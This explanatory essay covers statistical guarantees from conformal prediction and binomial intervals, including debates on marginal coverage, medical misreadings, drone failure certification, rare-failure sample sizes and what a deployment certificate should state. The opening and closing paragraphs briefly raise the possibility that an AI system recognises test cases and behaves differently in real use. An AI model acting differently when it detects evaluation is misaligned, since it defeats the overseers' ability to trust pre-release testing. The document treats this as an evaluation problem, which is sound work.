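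Even a million more test runs would only measure the 0.59% more precisely. It is better to deploy the system, then label a random sample of its real uses. The assistant cannot detect in advance which answers will be sampled, so the sampled uses are exchangeable with the others from the same period. But this guarantee is available only after any harm has happened. A developer who needs assurance before release has to make tests harder to recognise or show that recognising them makes no difference.

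### Whether an average is enough

Recht argues more broadly that marginal guarantees are often not very useful. Jessica Hullman, in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, summarises his case and responds to it. Users would like the guarantee to hold for their particular input, but no distribution-free method can provide this with informative sets. Failing that, they would like it to hold for their particular calibration set, which takes much more data. Recht also complains that researchers care more about the guarantee than about the width of the intervals. With only two calibration cases, a 95% set has to include every possible answer.

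In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, Cherian responds to the point about the calibration set by conceding much of the guarantee's value. Someone unfamiliar with conformal prediction would use the 90th percentile of prediction errors on held-out cases. With 100 cases, that is the 90th smallest error, and average coverage is 90/101, or 89.1%. The conformal rule uses the 91st, which raises average coverage to 90.1%. This correction is small compared with the variation in coverage between calibration sets, which is about 3 points under either rule. Cherian suggests describing conformal prediction as a way to remove bias from an estimated quantile. He thinks its usefulness comes mainly from the score and from holding out data.

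He adds that the correction matters most for extreme quantiles and small samples. With 100 cases and a 1% error level, the ordinary percentile misses 1.98% of the time on average, and the conformal rule 0.99%. In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) gives new arguments that split conformal prediction's coverage for the calibration data at hand is close to its target with high probability. Recht's objection about the calibration set therefore applies mostly to small calibration sets.

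His complaint about the input is harder to answer. A comment under Hullman's post gives a practical version of it. A 90% coverage guarantee doesn't imply that sets with only one answer are right at least 90% of the time, though people may assume it does. Suppose 1,000 cases yield 400 single-answer sets and 600 larger ones. If 70 of the single answers are wrong and 30 of the larger sets miss the correct answer, overall coverage is 90%, but a clinic that acted on single answers without further checks would be wrong in 17.5% of those cases. It could find this out by counting the errors among single-answer sets separately.

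Recht also argues that intervals hardly matter if people can correct their mistakes later, because a plain prediction followed by corrective action is then nearly optimal. Hullman disagrees because a doctor who can revise a treatment plan still has to choose one today, and a prediction set may remind her of a diagnosis she had not considered. Another commenter objects that after a wrong diagnosis the remaining options are usually worse than the original ones. A third describes a candidate forecast to get 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The plain prediction is a loss, but the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning.

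Average coverage is the right quantity for a user with many similar, low-stakes cases. A health insurer that predicts next year's claims for a million customers, for example, mostly cares about its total error. But a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy doesn't care how often the hospital's prediction sets are right for other people. Hullman reasonably concludes that one can't judge the method without looking at the particular decision and at what people would use instead. So 90% coverage doesn't justify using a system without evidence about the decisions people make with it.

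### How medical papers misread the guarantee

Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists four misreadings that she found in papers on medical uses.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over patients, so its error rate may not be right for a particular patient. This is true even though the prediction sets depend on each patient's data and can differ in size between patients. It is easy to mistake the sets for individual measures of uncertainty, and a commentary in *Nature Medicine* described the method as producing personalised measures.

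The nonconformity score compares a candidate answer with the model's prediction. It doesn't measure how unusual a new patient is, so it doesn't protect against distribution shift. If someone gives a skin classifier a photograph of a carpet and it assigns 0.99 to eczema, the prediction set contains only "eczema", with no sign that the image doesn't show skin.

Hullman disputes the suggestion in some papers that newer methods keep coverage under any shift without further knowledge, arguing that the user always has to choose something, such as the class of shifts the method should withstand. Adaptive conformal inference guarantees coverage over the long run, which is little help to the next patient, although the method appears to avoid such a choice.

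Some conformal methods guarantee coverage for each label or for chosen groups. Some sceptics overlook these methods and reject conformal prediction because the basic split method can have poor coverage in subgroups. A fair evaluation has to specify which method is being evaluated.

### Certifying a failure rate directly

Engineers sometimes want to certify a failure rate when no prediction set is involved. Suppose a neural network steers a drone that crashes with unknown probability b from a random starting position. The engineers simulate many flights to show that b is small. Several control engineering papers used calibration-conditional conformal prediction for this purpose, but Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that the resulting certificates are not valid.

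In these papers the score is effectively 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe flight. The prediction set for the next flight is either "safe" alone or "safe or crash", depending on how many calibration flights crashed. The theorem guarantees that, with a stated confidence, this set contains the next flight's outcome with a stated probability. The method can satisfy this guarantee by returning both outcomes often enough, but a set with both outcomes gives no information about b.

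Coppola and Mazo show this with two calibration flights and a method that returns "safe" unless both crash. For any number E chosen beforehand, the theorem gives coverage of at least 1 − E with confidence of at least E², which is 81% when E = 0.9. An engineer who sees one crash and one safe flight may conclude with 81% confidence that the crash probability b is at most 0.9. But if b is 0.95, the set "safe" covers only 5% of flights. The theorem still holds, but only because both calibration flights crash 90% of the time and the method then returns "safe" and "crash" together.

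The note is right about what the theorem proves, but it goes too far in suggesting that nothing about b can follow. Suppose the engineer reports "b is at most 0.9" when the set is "safe" and otherwise reports no limit. If b is 0.95, this report is false about 10% of the time, which is less than the 19% allowed at 81% confidence. The error rate also stays below 19% for any other b above 0.9, so the rule gives a valid but crude confidence bound. Choosing E and the error level after counting the crashes is a more serious mistake. The theorem requires both to be chosen in advance, and Coppola and Mazo found that one of the papers broke this rule.

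They recommend the classical confidence intervals for a proportion, such as Clopper and Pearson's from 1934. For an upper limit with 95% confidence, the engineer finds the crash probability b at which the observed number of crashes or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. With 3 crashes in 1,000 flights, the limit is about 0.77%. With no crashes, it is 0.30%. Setting the rank in the conformal theorem to the observed number of crashes gives the same limit, but Clopper and Pearson's proof, rather than the conformal theorem, justifies choosing the rank after seeing the data.

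The same advice applies outside engineering. If a deployed system gives one answer or takes one action, the simplest way to certify it is to sample its cases at random, count the failures and compute a binomial interval for the failure rate. Conformal prediction is useful when the system has a threshold to set. Both methods need the sample to represent real use, so the drone's simulator has to model the wind accurately.

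### Rare and severe failures

The failures people fear most are rare, and guarantees against rare failures need far more data. An informative guarantee at error level α needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled cases, which is 9,999 for α = 10⁻⁴. With exactly 9,999 cases, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. The actual miss rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 for about 37% of calibration sets and 2 in 10,000 for about 14%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the user needs about three times as many cases.

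| Error level | Cases for an informative set | Cases for 95% confidence | Labelling time at five minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 2,496 hours |

The labelling times are for the third column, and the time in the last row is more than a year's work for one person. The third column also gives the number of failure-free cases that a binomial interval requires. At the strictest level, a single failure raises the requirement from about 30,000 cases to about 47,400.

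The other premises also become stricter as α shrinks. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 comes from a source that was absent from the calibration data, and the system fails on all of them. These failures are negligible at α = 0.1, but at α = 10⁻⁴ they raise the failure rate to about eleven times the limit. The developer therefore has to know the mix of cases in deployment to much better than 1 part in 1,000. The labellers must also make mistakes less often than the system does.

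Even a true guarantee can permit many failures. A system that handles a million requests a day at an error level of 10⁻⁴ may fail 100 times a day. The guarantee also assumes that nobody is looking for failures. If 1 in 10,000 random requests triggers a failure, a person who tries 10,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one. A skilled attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random, may need fewer.

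Knowing where failures can occur reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose severe failures are possible only when an assistant handles medication doses, which make up 1% of its requests. To keep the overall rate below 10⁻⁴, the rate among dose requests only has to stay below 1%. An informative guarantee then takes 99 labelled dose requests instead of 9,999, and 95% confidence takes 299 instead of 29,956. The saving depends on the claim that the other 99% of requests are harmless. If the assistant can also do severe harm when it drafts an email, the certificate is wrong, and the 299 dose requests contain no evidence about email requests.

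A second approach is to measure something that precedes the failure and happens more often. Engineers can record how close each simulated flight came to an obstacle, and calibrate the distance. A thousand flights without a crash still provide a thousand distances, and a trend towards smaller ones is an early warning. However, to turn these distances into a crash rate of 1 in 10,000, the engineers have to assume how the smallest distances are distributed, which is an assumption about events they have not seen.

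### What people do with prediction sets

When a person makes the final decision, the guarantee applies to the prediction set, not to the person's choice. Suppose the sets have 95% coverage, and a doctor picks the right diagnosis 80% of the time when the set contains it. If she never chooses a diagnosis outside the set, she is right 76% of the time. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the sets help people make better decisions.

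Hullman describes a study from her laboratory, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Participants labelled images with no help, with the model's top answer and its probability, with its top ten answers and their probabilities, or with a conformal set at 95% coverage. Some images were similar to the model's training data, and the researchers altered others to make them different.

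On the familiar kind of image, the sets offered little benefit over the other displays and sometimes reduced accuracy. On the altered images, people shown the sets were slightly more accurate, possibly because the sets contained the right label for 95% of those images in the experiment, compared with 83% for the top ten answers and 70% for the top answer alone. But the sets averaged about 11 labels for easy familiar images and 61 for hard altered ones, and some had more than 100. With lists that long, it is not surprising that the sets helped only a little.

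The experiment doesn't show what happens when the guarantee fails badly. Coverage across all the altered images dropped but stayed above 80%, and Hullman writes that the researchers would have had to pick unusual images deliberately to break it. Her results are therefore most relevant to shifts under which coverage falls only modestly, and she doubts that anyone can count on a modest drop in advance.

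A preregistered randomised trial, which its researchers summarise in a comment under her earlier post, found that people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. This result is more favourable than that of Hullman's experiment, but the two don't contradict each other because they made different comparisons. The trial suggests that it is better for set size to vary with the difficulty of the case, while Hullman's experiment suggests that such sets don't necessarily beat a short list with probabilities.

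Hullman raises the possibility of withholding prediction sets that are likely to mislead, such as those with a single answer. A deployment could also use the size of the set only to decide which cases a second person reviews. The relevant error rate is then that of the whole process, including the reviewers.

### What knowledge of mechanism adds

Calibration data describe past conditions, so judging whether coverage will hold under new ones requires knowing why the past errors were the size they were. A commenter who works with health insurance claims expected COVID-19 to ruin the coverage of his predictions, but reports that it did not. In the supply-chain study described earlier, which measured coverage carefully, it fell as low as 12% after the pandemic began. Although the first case is only an anecdote, the two show that knowing a pandemic occurred is a poor way to predict how much coverage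 will fall. A better prediction would require knowing how the pandemic affected the relation between the inputs and the labels in each case.

Suppose a car maker predicts braking distance from speed and has data only for speeds between 30 and 50 km/h. The distance is 5 metres at 30 km/h and 14 metres at 50 km/h. A straight line through these points predicts 36 metres at 100 km/h, but braking distance grows with the square of speed, which gives 56 metres. A conformal interval of ±1 metre around the line has high coverage on the calibration data and misses by about 20 metres at 100 km/h. Density-ratio weights would not fix this, because no calibration case has a speed of 100 km/h, and a valid interval would be infinite.

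With the physical law, the user can restate the problem so that exchangeability becomes more plausible. If the calibration errors are within 10% of the predicted distance, and the causes of error, such as worn tyres and wet roads, act in proportion to that distance, the interval at 100 km/h is 56 metres plus or minus 5.6. Proportionality is still an assumption, since brakes may overheat at high speeds and add an error that never appears at 50 km/h, but an engineer can examine it and test it with a few runs at high speed.

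The Post's 2024 model also uses prior knowledge. State voting rules affect the order in which officials count different kinds of ballot, so a county's partial count is off in a fairly predictable direction within a state. The model estimates this error from other places in the same state and corrects for it before calibration. The conformal step then has to handle only the remaining errors, which are easier to defend as exchangeable than the partial counts were.

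Such knowledge also comes from past experience, so it is still subject to Hume's problem of induction, but it draws on much wider experience than one calibration set. Observations of thousands of vehicles in all kinds of conditions support the law for braking distance, for example. For many systems that people now want to certify, including language models, no comparable law relates a new kind of request to the size of the error, so fresh labelled cases from the new conditions are the only good evidence.

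### What an accurate certificate would state

A certificate should let a reader check each premise. The table gives an example for the message classifier, with invented figures.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Classifier version 4.2 with its current instructions and score |
| Population | Messages that customers sent in September 2026, by email or chat; no transcribed phone calls |
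| Sample | 1,000 messages that the firm drew at random on 1 October, after the classifier had processed them |
| Labels | Two employees labelled each message and disagreed on 3%; a third decided those cases |
| Guarantee | With 90% confidence over the draw of the sample, the sets cover at least 90% of September's messages; the threshold is the 913th smallest score |
| Usefulness | The sets contain 1.3 of the three labels on average, and 74% contain only one label |
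| Single-answer sets | In a second random sample, 88% of single answers were correct |
| Small groups | In the second sample, the sets included "order" for 17 of 20 orders; the 95% interval is 62% to 97% |
| Rare failures | A type of failure that never occurred among the 1,000 messages may still affect up to 0.3% of messages, with 95% confidence |
| Later use | The firm expects October to December to resemble September; it knows of a price change in November that could raise complaints |
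| Expiry | The certificate lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the firm changes the model, the instructions or the labelling rules |
| Monitoring | Employees label 200 random messages a month and report the miss rate |
| Not covered | The cost of sending a complaint to the wrong team, and what employees do with the sets |

The guarantee covers the messages that customers sent in September, and the entry on later use is a forecast by people who know the business. The two entries should be kept separate because the random draw justifies the first, while the second is only as good as the firm's knowledge of what is about to change. A reader who disagrees about the price change can reject the forecast and still accept the September figure.

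For some systems, the developer can't fill in every row. A developer who has not yet released a product has no real messages to sample, so the population entry must describe the test cases, and the entry for later use must give reasons to expect real requests to resemble them. If the system might recognise a test, the developer must also give reasons to expect it to behave the same way in real use. For an agent, the sample should consist of whole tasks, and the entry for rare failures will often be the most important one. If none of 300 sampled tasks has a severe failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the severe failure rate is below 1%, but can't claim anything stronger without further assumptions.
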